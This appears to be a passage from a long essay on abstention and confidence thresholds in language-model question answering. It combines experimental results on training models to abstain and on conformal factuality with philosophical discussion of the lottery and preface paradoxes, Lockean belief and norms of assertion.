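|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, the reverse of the required order. Moon thinks the choice of training thresholds may be the cause. At 0.9, the target was an answer for only 3.3% of the training questions, so the model was learning from one threshold with a mix of answers and abstentions and another at which it should almost always abstain.

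Training on four thresholds worked better than training on two. Coverage now fell steadily as the threshold rose, and the share of questions with inconsistent decisions, such as a refusal at 0.5 and an answer at 0.75, fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. The model also scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training, but not at 0.75. At every unseen threshold, its decisions matched the external rule for a neighbouring trained threshold at least as well as the rule for the unseen threshold itself. This was a single training run with 50% more examples, so the improvement may not be due to the extra thresholds alone.

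### A habit that one sentence can undo

Moon then added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, this raised coverage for the model trained on two thresholds from 1% to about 94%, and training on four thresholds did not prevent the increase. The original model's coverage also rose, from 38% to 97%, so the sensitivity existed before training and training did not remove it. When Moon stated the rule as points lost for errors, the model trained on two thresholds answered 32% to 42% of questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty rose.

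Neither a request for brevity nor the line that offered "I abstain" as a reply has any bearing on the evidence or the stakes. Training had not damaged the model's knowledge, since the model was slightly more accurate than before when told never to abstain. The abstentions therefore look more like a way of speaking tied to particular prompts than a threshold the model applies to its confidence.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Moon trained a copy of OLMo 3 to decline questions on which another model had low confidence. When both answered the same share of questions, this copy chose which ones to answer about as well as the version trained on its own confidence. Moon concludes that the training had taught "a difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge".

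The results for Qwen2.5-7B were better. Training on two thresholds raised its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, and its own labels worked better than another model's. One reason may be that 29% of its training questions had an answer as the target at 0.9, so it saw many more examples of confident answering than OLMo 3 did. This was one training run tested on 500 questions, but it is a counterexample to the idea that such training can only teach a verbal habit.

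Moon also tried to train confidence directly, by teaching the models to report their recalibrated P(True) as a percentage. In two of three runs, OLMo 3 learned to report 29% for nearly every answer, which made it less overconfident than before but made its reports useless for choosing among answers. Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary its reports, and applying an external cutoff of 0.75 to them scored 0.074.

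### Training a separate selector

An engineer can train a second component to check a model's answers instead of training the model itself. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Qwen3-14B produced four candidate answers to each of 2,000 training questions. A second copy of the model, with a small set of adjustable weights, then learned to predict from the question and a candidate whether the candidate was correct. After recalibration on other questions, the system gave an answer only if the second copy's score for it exceeded the cutoff.

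Averaged over cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector's coverage on TriviaQA (the share of questions answered) was 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for a filter on the original model's recalibrated P(True). Selective risk, the share of given answers that were wrong, fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Almost all the extra coverage came from the higher cutoff. At 0.85, the filter let through only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector let through 20.9%. At 0.65, coverage was about the same for both, but selective risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%.

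The selector improved the confidence score itself, raising AUROC from 0.779 for the original P(True) to 0.852. Recalibrating the original score with the selector's training labels produced no gain, so the selector must have learned something about questions and answers that the original score did not capture. Its three training runs took under two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement-learning runs.

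On NQ-Open, the selector again did better than the original filter, but 43.0% of the answers it gave were wrong. Its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than the zero it would have scored by always abstaining. After the researchers corrected the grading mistakes they had found by hand, the score was −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than abstaining.

Moon found a similar problem with the simpler external cutoff. It worked fairly well for OLMo 3 when it was calibrated on TriviaQA questions and tested on a set drawn partly from TriviaQA. It scored 0.112 at a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.036 at 0.75, but slightly below zero at 0.9. Moon also applied cutoffs calibrated on TriviaQA to all 12 checkpoints on PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects. At 0.75, they let through 29% of answers, and only about 52% of those were right. Never answering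 would have scored better, as would the prompt that simply offered "I abstain" as a reply.

Moving the calibration from PopQA to TriviaQA had a milder effect. At 0.75, the cutoff was too strict and let through only 11% of answers, but the score was still slightly above zero. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of answers, so in both directions the only error was in where the cutoff fell.

Raising an external cutoff therefore never increases the number of answers, a guarantee that training the model to abstain has not reliably provided. The cutoff does not guarantee that the answers are good enough. As with conformal methods, the calibration questions must resemble the ones users will ask, and the engineer also has to run an extra check on every answer.

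### Whose belief does a filter express?

Suppose a model is asked where Noether came from and answers "Erlangen" with a raw P(True) of 0.95. Only 60% of its past answers with such scores were right, so recalibration lowers the score to 0.6. That is below the cutoff of 0.75, so the system replaces the answer with "I don't know". It is not obvious whether it is the model or the system as a whole that doesn't believe Noether came from Erlangen.

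It is hard to say that the answering model does. It produced "Erlangen" before the filter acted, and if someone asks it in a new conversation which university was closest to Noether's birthplace, it may still reason from Erlangen. Recalibration makes the attribution even harder, because a score of 0.95 might become 0.8 after calibration on TriviaQA and 0.6 after calibration on PopQA. As with the hospital and the website, the same model state would then lead to an answer in one system and an abstention in the other.

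A learned selector is a better candidate, since it has its own score for the claim that this answer is correct, but its doubt is about another model's answer. Zhang and colleagues did something similar, using the confidence of a model trained to say "sure" or "unsure" to score a differently trained model's answers. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on familiar topics in the ParaRel question set, this gave an average precision of 79.7%, compared with 89.4% from the answering model's own agreement scores. On MMLU, the other model's confidence did slightly better, with 60.2% against 58.7%. One model's confidence evidently can't simply replace another's, even when both began as the same model.

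We might naturally attribute the belief to the whole system instead, much as people say that a newspaper doubts a story when its editor refuses to print what a reporter is sure of. But a newspaper's doubt can also affect what it investigates next and which other stories it prints. In the simple systems described here, the filter's output only determines whether one answer appears. If a credence has to guide more than one decision, it is hard to find one in the filter.

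A threshold inside the model would avoid the problem, because the same model would have the confidence, apply the threshold and output "I don't know". OLMo 3 doesn't fit, because asking it to be brief was enough to make it answer. Qwen2.5-7B comes closer, because it learned more from its own record than from another model's. But Moon's Qwen results do not show whether its abstentions depend on a threshold for belief or only on a rule for when to answer.

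## Can all the answers above the cutoff be believed together?

A cutoff applies to each answer separately, but people combine the answers they get. A student might ask a system about fifty mathematicians and put all its answers into one essay. Each claim may be probable enough to believe, yet the essay almost certainly contains a mistake. Philosophers have discussed this problem since the early 1960s, mostly as an objection to the Lockean thesis.

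### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg devised the lottery paradox, which starts with a fair lottery that has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so with a Lockean threshold of 0.99, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true. If it is always rational to combine rational beliefs into a single belief, then it is rational to believe the contradiction that no ticket will win and one will.

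David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, is about an author who has carefully checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She knows that even careful authors make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book must contain some errors. Because she has checked each statement individually, one can't answer this paradox, as one might answer Kyburg's lottery paradox, by saying that bare statistics don't justify a belief.

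A long answer from a language model is like the author's book. Suppose it contains 50 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95. The probability that all of them are true is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and on average 2.5 of them are false. A reader with a threshold of 0.9 should believe each claim and also believe, with a credence of 0.92, that at least one is false.

### How many beliefs it takes to conflict

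A high threshold does prevent small sets of beliefs from conflicting. Suppose that *n* claims can't all be true. Then at most *n* − 1 of them are true however things turn out, so the expected number of true claims is at most *n* − 1. That expected number is the sum of the claims' probabilities. The claims therefore can't all have probabilities above (*n* − 1)/*n*, because the sum would then be above *n* − 1.

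No lower limit would work, because in a fair lottery with *n* tickets each ticket's chance of losing is (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table applies the bound to three cutoffs, counting a claim as believed if its probability is above the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Beliefs that are sure to be consistent | Smallest fair lottery in which she believes every ticket will lose | Chance that 50 independent claims with this probability are all true |
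|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Any 4 | 5 tickets | About 1 in 1.8 million |
| 0.9 | Any 10 | 11 tickets | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | Any 100 | 101 tickets | 60.5% |

Raising the threshold therefore postpones the paradox without removing it, since for any threshold below 1 there is a large enough lottery.

Hawthorne and Bovens use versions of both paradoxes to work out precisely how belief relates to credence. We can then estimate a person's threshold from her beliefs alone. If she believes of each ticket in a fair ten-ticket lottery that it will lose, but doesn't believe this in a five-ticket lottery, her threshold is at least 0.8 and below 0.9. An author who believes all 50 statements in her book, and also that at least one is false, has 51 beliefs that can't all be true, so her threshold must be below 50/51, or about 0.98.

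The bound holds for probabilities, but a system's confidence scores may not behave like them. The Qwen model that stated a probability above 0.5 for both a claim and its negation could contradict itself in just two answers.

### Giving up conjunction

Kyburg responded by giving up the rule that lets people freely conjoin their beliefs. Foley agreed, and accepted that someone can rationally hold beliefs she knows to be jointly inconsistent. David Christensen defends a similar position, on which logic constrains a rational person's credences but does not require her outright beliefs to be consistent.

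The scoring rules for abstention partly support this view. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so the cutoff is 0.9, and someone asks a system about each ticket in an 11-ticket lottery. Each ticket has a 10/11 chance of losing, or about 0.91, so the system should answer that every ticket will lose. It will then get ten answers right and one wrong, for a total of 1 point. It could avoid the inconsistency by abstaining on one ticket, but its expected total would fall to 0.91. Abstaining on all of them would score 0.

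The drawback is that a person can no longer rely on what follows from several of her beliefs together. With a threshold of 0.9, she might believe that Noether came from Erlangen and that Gauss came from Brunswick, each with a credence of 0.92. If the claims are independent, her credence in the conjunction is only 0.85, so she should not believe it. This makes ordinary arguments with several premises look unreliable.

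Makinson, in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, partly restores conjunction by treating it as a "lossy" rule. People may still combine their beliefs, but they lose some probability each time. If two claims each have at most a 5% chance of being false, their conjunction has at most a 10% chance of being false. An argument from two well-supported premises can therefore still be good, while one from fifty may be worthless. Makinson also looks for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs. The bound suggests one test. If belief requires a credence above 0.75, a conflict among four beliefs proves that the person's credences are incoherent and that at least one of them has to change, but a conflict among 1,001 beliefs does not prove this.

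In *Belief Revision from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2023) point out another, less obvious problem. A Lockean can lose a belief by learning something she already believed. With a threshold of 0.75, she believes that ticket 1 in a five-ticket lottery will lose and that ticket 2 will too. When she learns that ticket 1 has lost, ticket 2's chance of losing falls from 4/5 to 3/4. That is no longer above her threshold, so she must stop believing that ticket 2 will lose.

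If her threshold *t* is below about 0.62, such a discovery can make her believe the opposite of what she believed before. Suppose her credences in two claims, *A* and *B*, are both above *t*. Her credence that *A* is true and *B* false must then be below 1 − *t*, so after she learns *A*, her credence that *B* is false is below (1 − *t*)/*t*. She can then believe that *B* is false only if (1 − *t*)/*t* is greater than *t*, which requires *t* to be below about 0.62.

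### When Lockean beliefs are closed

Some Lockeans don't have to give up anything, because their credences happen to make their beliefs deductively closed, meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs taken together. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* shows that this happens exactly when one believed claim entails all the others and each possibility that claim allows is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together.

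For example, suppose someone's credences about Noether's birthplace are 0.60 for Erlangen, 0.30 for Göttingen, 0.05 for Munich and 0.05 for Nuremberg. With a threshold of 0.8, her strongest belief is that Noether came from Erlangen or Göttingen, which has a credence of 0.90. Göttingen has a credence of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for the two excluded cities together, so her beliefs are closed. With a threshold of 0.92, she believes that it was not Munich and that it was not Nuremberg, at 0.95 each. But her credence that it was neither is only 0.90, so raising the threshold has made her beliefs no longer closed.

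In a fair lottery, the condition fails at every threshold at which she believes anything she isn't certain of. For the 50 independent claims, only one set of beliefs is closed and goes beyond certainties. The strongest belief in that set is that at least one of the 50 claims is true, and the set requires a threshold so close to 1 that nobody would use it. So the result explains when the paradoxes don't arise, but it can't help the reader of a long answer.

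### Stability under new evidence

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory requires a person's beliefs to be deductively closed. According to *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, a high enough probability is necessary for belief in this theory but not sufficient. A person's strongest belief must also be stable, which means that her credence in it stays above the threshold whenever she learns something consistent with it.

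Stability is stricter than closure. If the person in the last example learns that Noether did not come from Erlangen, her credence in "Erlangen or Göttingen" falls from 0.90 to 0.75 (0.30/0.40). That belief is stable with a threshold of 0.72 but not with a threshold of 0.8, even though her Lockean beliefs were closed.

Stable beliefs are useful for making plans, since a plan is of little use if the next discovery may overturn its assumptions. But the requirement rules out many beliefs that seem reasonable. In one of Goodman and Salow's examples, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. We can be more than 99% confident that this will take at most seven flips. But if the first six flips land tails, the chance of heads on the seventh is only one half, so the belief is not stable. The same problem arises for any other limit on the number of flips. Goodman and Salow also consider a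 stronger version of the theory, in which the requirement still applies after each discovery. They report that the only substantial belief this version allows about the number of flips is that there will be just one, which has a chance of only one half.

Leitgeb can reply that stability depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. If she considers only whether there will be more than seven flips, her belief that there won't be is stable, because she has set aside the detailed discoveries that could undermine it. This defence is reasonable, but it makes her beliefs depend on the question she is considering.

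### Beliefs relative to a question

Goodman and Salow accept that dependence from the start. Their theory ranks the possible answers to a question from most to least probable and takes them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold, with equally probable answers included or left out together. A person believes that one of the included answers is right, and believes everything that follows from that. A set built this way always has a total probability of at least the threshold, while the prediction sets that conformal methods return can fall below it.

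With a threshold of 0.92, someone with the credences given earlier has to include all four cities, so she has no beliefs about which of them it was. Unlike the Lockean, she doesn't rule out Munich and Nuremberg separately without also ruling them out together. Learning something she already believed also never makes her give up a belief.

She may give up beliefs after other discoveries, and Goodman and Salow think she should. With a threshold of 0.99, she first believes the coin will land heads within seven flips. After seeing one tail, she believes it will land heads within the next seven, so she now allows for eight flips in total.

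In a stranger case, a deck of cards is 90% likely to be normal and 10% likely to consist of 52 aces of spades. With a threshold of 0.85, someone who considers whether the deck is normal believes that it is. She then draws the ace of spades. The probability that the deck was normal and she would draw this card was 0.9/52, or about 0.017, while the probability that it was the trick deck and she would draw it was 0.1. Her credence in the trick deck therefore rises to just over 0.85, and she now believes the deck is not normal. Yet nothing she believed before the draw ruled out drawing that card from a normal deck. If she had considered both which deck it was and which card she would draw, she would have had no beliefs about either before the draw.

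The theory's main drawback is that changing the question can change what a person believes even when her evidence stays the same. Goodman and Salow give the example of 100 flips of a fair coin. Someone who asks whether more than 90 will land heads can believe that no more than 90 will. If she instead asks what the exact sequence will be, all the answers are equally likely, so she can't rule any out and loses her belief about the number of heads.

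Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a reader of the answer with 50 independent claims considers which of them are true. The cases with four or fewer errors have a total probability of 0.896, just short of the threshold, so the theory requires her to include the cases with five errors as well. She therefore believes that at least 45 of the claims are true, without believing any particular one, which seems a sensible attitude to a long answer. But if she considers each claim separately, she believes all 50. The theory makes her beliefs about any one question consistent, but the preface paradox returns when we combine her beliefs about different questions.

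### Making the whole answer pass

An engineer might try to solve the problem by raising the cutoff for each claim. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false (the union bound). If each of 50 claims has a probability of at least 0.998, the chance of any error is at most 50 × 0.002, or 10%. All 50 claims are then at least 90% likely to be true together, however they depend on one another.

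Independence would hardly relax the requirement, because 50 independent claims would still need a probability of about 0.9979 each. Few claims can meet such a cutoff, and confirming that they do is hard. To be 95% sure that an error rate is at most 0.2%, an engineer would have to check about 1,500 claims and find no mistakes.

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead find a cutoff by checking whether whole answers contain errors. Their method, conformal factuality, has a language model write an answer, split it into claims and score each claim. In the best-performing version, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it.

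The engineer then needs calibration questions whose answers people have checked claim by claim. Suppose an answer has true claims scoring 5 and 4, a false one scoring 2, and another true one scoring 1. Any cutoff above 2 removes the false claim, but it also removes the true claim that scored 1. For each calibration answer, the engineer finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. With 99 answers and a target of 90%, she uses the 90th lowest of these cutoffs. By the usual conformal argument, a new answer then has at least a 90% chance that every claim left in it is true. A final step merges the remaining claims into readable text.

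This guarantee is about the conjunction, so it addresses the preface paradox directly. The claims don't need to be independent or have probabilities of 0.998, because false claims may be concentrated in a few bad answers. But the guarantee holds only on average, like other conformal guarantees.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets and checked the claims by hand. Before filtering, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors. Removing about half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, and for mathematics problems, removing about a tenth had a similar effect. In a biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, filtering removed the claims about his party,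 his campaigns and his work as a historian. It left only the years of his birth and death and the claim that he was a political activist from Bessarabia.

They also describe a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims is true. This resembles the belief that at least 45 of 50 claims are true. They found that weakening the guarantee saved only slightly more claims.

### Empty answers and missing steps

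An answer with no claims left contains no false ones, so it counts as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested systems that get reference material with each question. They found that strict targets often left the answers empty or uninformative, so they recommend also reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many of those are free of errors. The guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the calibration questions.

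*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that the model answered using retrieved documents. "Fully supported" means that no unsupported claim remains. The last column excludes empty answers and can be calculated from the other columns.

| Target | Fully supported, share of all answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers | Fully supported, share of non-empty answers |
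|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 61.7% | 100% | 100% | 61.7% |
| 90% | 89.7% | 41.3% | 61.1% | 83% |
| 95% | 96.3% | 11.1% | 21.0% | 82% |

Raising the target from 90% to 95% removed about two-thirds of the remaining non-empty answers without making the others more reliable. With either target, a user who sees an answer should be about 82% or 83% confident that it is fully supported. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) therefore reports support among non-empty answers as a separate measure. The experiment split only 60 questions into calibration and test halves, so the exact figures may not carry over to other data.

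Reliability also varies by topic. In tests with Mistral 7B and a 95% target, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that the original method often overshot or undershot the target for particular categories of question. A version that adapts the cutoff to the question generally came closer to the target.

Removing claims one at a time can also ruin an argument. If the filter deletes the third step of a proof and keeps the fourth, every remaining line may be true, but the fourth no longer follows from the others. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) tries to keep the remaining claims coherent as well as factual. It uses a graph of how the claims depend on each other and keeps a step only if the steps it relies on are also kept. But according to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*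 (2026), the method's guarantee assumes that the true dependencies are known, and in practice they may not be.

### Consistency across separate answers

Conformal factuality treats one long answer as a unit. Most question-answering systems handle each question separately, and it is less clear whether their users are entitled to consistency from one answer to the next.

It seems that small sets of answers above the cutoff should be consistent. If a system with a cutoff of 0.75 answers that Noether was born in Erlangen and, when someone rewords the question, that she was born in Munich, the two scores can't both be accurate probabilities. By the bound, the same is true of any conflict among up to four answers. The system could reasonably withhold those answers until an engineer resolves the conflict.

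A system that answers 1,000 questions with 95% accuracy gets about 50 wrong, and its answers may well conflict with one another or with known facts. Requiring consistency across so many answers would sometimes mean withholding good ones only because they belong to a large set. In the 11-ticket lottery, the system would have to abstain on at least one ticket, and it has no reason to pick one over another. If 11 people each ask about their own ticket, it is hard to see how that abstention would help any of them.

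The case for a stricter standard is stronger when one person relies on all the answers at once. Suppose an engineer uses 20 of a system's answers to design a bridge, and the design is safe only if all of them are right. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. If the system receives 20 unrelated questions, it can't detect that the answers will be used together, so it should at least state that its cutoff applies to single answers. If it assembles the answers into a design itself, the cutoff should apply to the whole design.

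## Is a high enough probability enough for assertion?

An answer-or-abstain rule turns a score of 0.82 directly into the answer "Erlangen", whereas a person with a credence of 0.82 has to form the belief that Noether was born in Erlangen and then decide whether to tell anyone. The Lockean thesis may permit the belief, but it doesn't cover that decision. Many philosophers think that asserting something requires a stronger epistemic position than believing it does.

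A norm of assertion states the condition a speaker must meet before she may assert something. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) lists the main candidates: she must know the claim, believe it, be justified in believing it, or be right. A speaker who breaks the norm has still made an assertion, but others can criticize her for it.

### Lotteries and newspapers

Timothy Williamson defends the view that people should assert only what they know. In one of his arguments, a lottery draw has taken place but nobody has announced the result. Ann tells Ben flatly that his ticket did not win. There were a million tickets, and the odds are her only evidence. Her claim is true and has a probability of 0.999999 on that evidence, yet Ben could reasonably resent it when he learns that she had no inside information. A larger lottery wouldn't make her statement any better, so on this view no probability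 short of 1 is enough by itself to justify an assertion.

If Ann had read the winning number in a newspaper, she could have told Ben that he had lost, even though newspapers probably misprint numbers more than one time in a million. Probability can't explain why she could tell him this based on the newspaper but not based on the odds. Williamson's norm can explain it if people can learn from a newspaper, but not from the odds, that a ticket lost.

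The way people talk also seems to support the norm. People naturally respond to a plain statement with "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know. And "Your ticket didn't win, but I don't know that it didn't" sounds wrong, which the norm would explain, since the second half admits that the first half breaks it. Vollet (2020) argues that a stricter norm, requiring certainty, explains such facts better than one requiring knowledge.

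The knowledge norm gives engineers no cutoff. A score of 0.999999 isn't enough when it comes from lottery odds, while a much lower score may be enough when the answer comes from a reliable record. Because nobody can know something false, even a system with excellent evidence breaks the norm whenever its answer is wrong.

### Two answers with the same score

Lara Buchak, Dana Nelkin and Martin Smith argue that the problem already arises for belief, before assertion, because statistics alone can support a high credence in a claim without making it rational to believe it. In Buchak's example, someone's phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The owner's credence that Jake took it should be 10/11, or about 0.91, but it would be wrong to believe on these grounds that he did it and to blame him.

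This objection applies to language models too. Suppose someone asks a model where Noether was born and what nationality an obscure mathematician called K. Nakamura is. The model's training text included many biographies of Noether, and "Erlangen" scores 0.95. It included nothing about this Nakamura, but 95% of the mathematicians with that surname in the text were Japanese, so "Japanese" also scores 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.9, the model gives both answers without qualification.

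Smith's test is whether an error would need explaining. If Noether turned out not to come from Erlangen, the error would need an explanation, such as the biographies copying a mistake or the model mixing up two people. If Nakamura turned out to be Brazilian, the error would need no explanation, because one Nakamura in twenty isn't Japanese. So Smith could allow belief in "Erlangen" but not in "Japanese". Nelkin's reason is that a purely statistical inference involves no causal or explanatory connection between the belief and the fact. Had Noether been born in Munich, her biographies would probably have recorded that and the model would have answered differently, whereas it would have answered "Japanese" wherever Nakamura came from.

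A Lockean can reply that the two answers are equally likely to be right, so anyone who had to bet on them should accept the same odds for both. That is hard to deny, but even a Lockean has a reason not to *state* the two answers in the same way. Someone who reads "Japanese" will naturally assume that the system has information about this Nakamura, when it has only inferred the answer from the surname, as the reader could have done. The system will also be wrong about every Nakamura who isn't Japanese, so its errors fall on the same people every time.

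Whether a language model's answer is a base-rate guess depends on which facts affect the answer, even if the model learned only statistics about text. An engineer could test this by inventing another mathematician with the same surname. If "Japanese" still scores 0.95 for the invented person, the answer probably depends on the surname alone, whereas "Erlangen" should score much lower for an invented Noether. This test would provide information that no cutoff on the original score can.

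### Weak belief and weak assertion

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, accept that asserting something requires close to complete confidence, but argue that believing it only requires thinking it likely. One piece of evidence is that "Claire will probably win, but I don't think she'll win" sounds incoherent, while "Claire will probably win, but I don't know that she'll win" sounds fine. If they are right, a threshold only a little above one half might be enough for belief, but a system that used it as a cutoff for answering would often assert things it shouldn't.

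In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke replies that "believe" and "think" are unusual because other ordinary English expressions for attributing belief fail the tests these two words are supposed to pass. If so, the two words might be a poor guide to the attitude the Lockean thesis is about.

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) agree that belief is weak and argue that assertion is just as weak. (Dorst also defends the Lockean thesis by calculating expected accuracy.) They first argue from ordinary conversations. Miriam tells her friend Lucy that she has bought one of 2,000 lottery tickets instead of saving for retirement, and Lucy answers, "You're not going to win the lottery!" Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner, and when asked what John will bring, he says it will be Indian. In another lottery, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets and 1,500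 colleagues hold one each. "It'll be Claire" seems an acceptable answer to "Who will win?", although its probability is only 0.25.

Their second argument is that people often ask for a plain statement by asking what someone thinks. If Latif asks Marta what she thinks will happen in an election, she can reply, "Joe will win." Her reply would be odd if a plain statement required much more than the opinion he asked for.

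One objection is that these people are predicting or guessing, and that real assertions must meet a higher standard. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that this objection requires a way to tell assertions from guesses without mentioning that standard, and they know of none. They also give examples about the past, such as a parent who tells a child that a meteor 20 miles wide killed the dinosaurs. In their most extreme case, a quiz contestant says that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began, and the host tells her to guess. She can then properly say "The war started in 1760", even though it began in 1756.

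The quiz also weakens the argument from odd-sounding sentences. The contestant can admit that she doesn't know and then say "The war started in 1760", yet joining the two with "but" still sounds odd. So the oddness of the combined sentence doesn't show that the plain statement required knowledge.

In nearly all of these examples, though, the listener can tell how little the speaker has to go on. The quiz host has just asked for a guess, and Miriam knows that Lucy has no inside information about the lottery, but Ben had no such warning. Mandelkern and Dorst can allow for this, because they think the standard for assertion varies with context and is lower when everyone knows that certainty isn't available. Someone who looks up a birthplace usually expects a record, not a guess, so on Mandelkern and Dorst's account the standard should be fairly high. Prompting a model to make its best guess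 works like the quiz host's instruction, but only for people who have seen the prompt.

### Reasonable belief and loose speech

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Jennifer Lackey's norm, on which a speaker should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for her to believe it, and at least partly for that reason. She does not have to actually believe it. In one of Lackey's examples, a teacher with creationist beliefs tells her pupils what the scientific evidence shows about evolution. The teacher does nothing wrong, because it would be reasonable for her to believe what she tells them.

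This norm suits a language model, which may not have beliefs. If the Lockean thesis is true and its threshold is 0.75, a calibrated score above 0.75 makes an answer reasonable to believe, so 0.75 could also be the cutoff for giving it. The code outside the model even satisfies something like the second half of the norm, because it gives the answer on the basis of the high score. But people who disagree about what it is reasonable to believe will also disagree about what the norm allows. Someone who agrees with Smith, for example, would still exclude "Japanese" at 0.95.

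Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, compares plain statements with rounded numbers. Someone who says that Jones arrived at 3:00 usually means about 3:00, so 2:58 would be close enough. Similarly, "Jones smokes" usually conveys that it is close to certain that she smokes. Moss extends this to reports of belief, so that "Smith believes that Jones smokes" is true if Smith is close enough to certain for the purposes of the conversation. The word "absolutely" raises the standard for a plain claim, much as "exactly" does for a time.

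Moss thinks that even a threshold that moves with the context is too simple an account of belief. People can say that a train 30.6 seconds away is "thirty seconds" away, although the nearest second is 31, so there is no general rule for how much rounding is acceptable. People can also believe something whose probability is below one half. If Smith guesses that a jar holds 354 jellybeans, it may be fine to say that he believes there are 354, because that is the most likely exact number, even though its probability may be very low.

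On this account, a score of 0.82 might support "Erlangen" as an answer to a casual question. If the user then asks whether that is absolutely certain, the question raises the standard, and the same score no longer supports the claim. A system with one fixed cutoff can't adjust, though an engineer could program a higher cutoff for questions worded that way. Loose speech also depends on listeners being able to tell how loosely someone is speaking, and users rarely know a system's cutoff.

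The table shows what each view implies for a system that either gives a plain answer or abstains.

| View | Requirement for a plain answer | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson | Knowledge | None is high enough by itself |
| *Belief is weak* | Close to complete confidence | Close to 1 |
| Lackey | Belief would be reasonable | The Lockean threshold, if the thesis is true |
| Moss | Close enough to certainty for the purpose | Usually above 0.5, but not fixed |
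| Mandelkern and Dorst | Belief, in a weak sense | Varies, and can be below 0.5 |

### "Probably" as a third reply

People who are fairly confident but not sure often say "probably", which a rule with only two outcomes leaves out. In the mathematical model of conversation that Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021) present in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, a speaker may assert a plain claim if its probability is at least 0.9, and may call it likely if its probability is above 0.5. A system with the same two cutoffs would answer "Erlangen" at 0.95, "probably Erlangen" at 0.82, and "I don't know" at 0.45.

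In one of their examples, Chris's chance of coming to a party is 90%, 65% or 60%. The speaker knows which, while the listener thinks all three equally likely. The speaker could properly say that Chris is likely to come in all three cases, so the literal meaning of her saying it tells the listener nothing new. But if the chance were 90%, she would make the plain claim, that Chris will come, three times as often as the hedged one. A listener who hears the hedged claim and takes this into account lowers the probability of the 90% case from 33% to about 11%. The hedge is informative because the speaker could have left it out. If a system attached "probably" to every answer, its users would learn nothing from the word.

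The penalties for error can determine both cutoffs. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, a hedged answer earns half a point if right and loses half a point if wrong, and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, a plain answer earns 4*p* − 3 on average and a hedged one earns *p* − 0.5. Hedging beats abstaining when *p* is above 0.5, and a plain answer beats hedging when *p* is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A system that could not hedge would answer plainly at 0.82 and abstain at 0.7, but hedging has a higher expected score in both cases.

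Hedging also helps with bare statistics. Ann could have told Ben that his ticket almost certainly didn't win, and he would have had nothing to resent. The system could reply that Nakamura is "probably Japanese, judging by the surname", which shows how weak the evidence is as well as how likely the answer is. Moss thinks such statements directly express a person's credence and are not claims about her evidence. If so, a system that hedges can convey something like a credence without turning it into an outright belief. The rule for when to hedge would then have to depend on where the score came from, because both answers scored 0.95.

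All this assumes that users notice hedges and interpret them correctly. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When the explanations used the models' default wording, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people estimated accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports hedging, provided the hedges match a reasonably good confidence score. But the study asked people to judge answers, not act on them, so Kalai and colleagues' concern that some users ignore low-confidence warnings still stands.

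### Do chatbots assert anything?

A norm of assertion applies only to things that can assert. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a 15-degree room is faulty, but it hasn't violated a norm of assertion.

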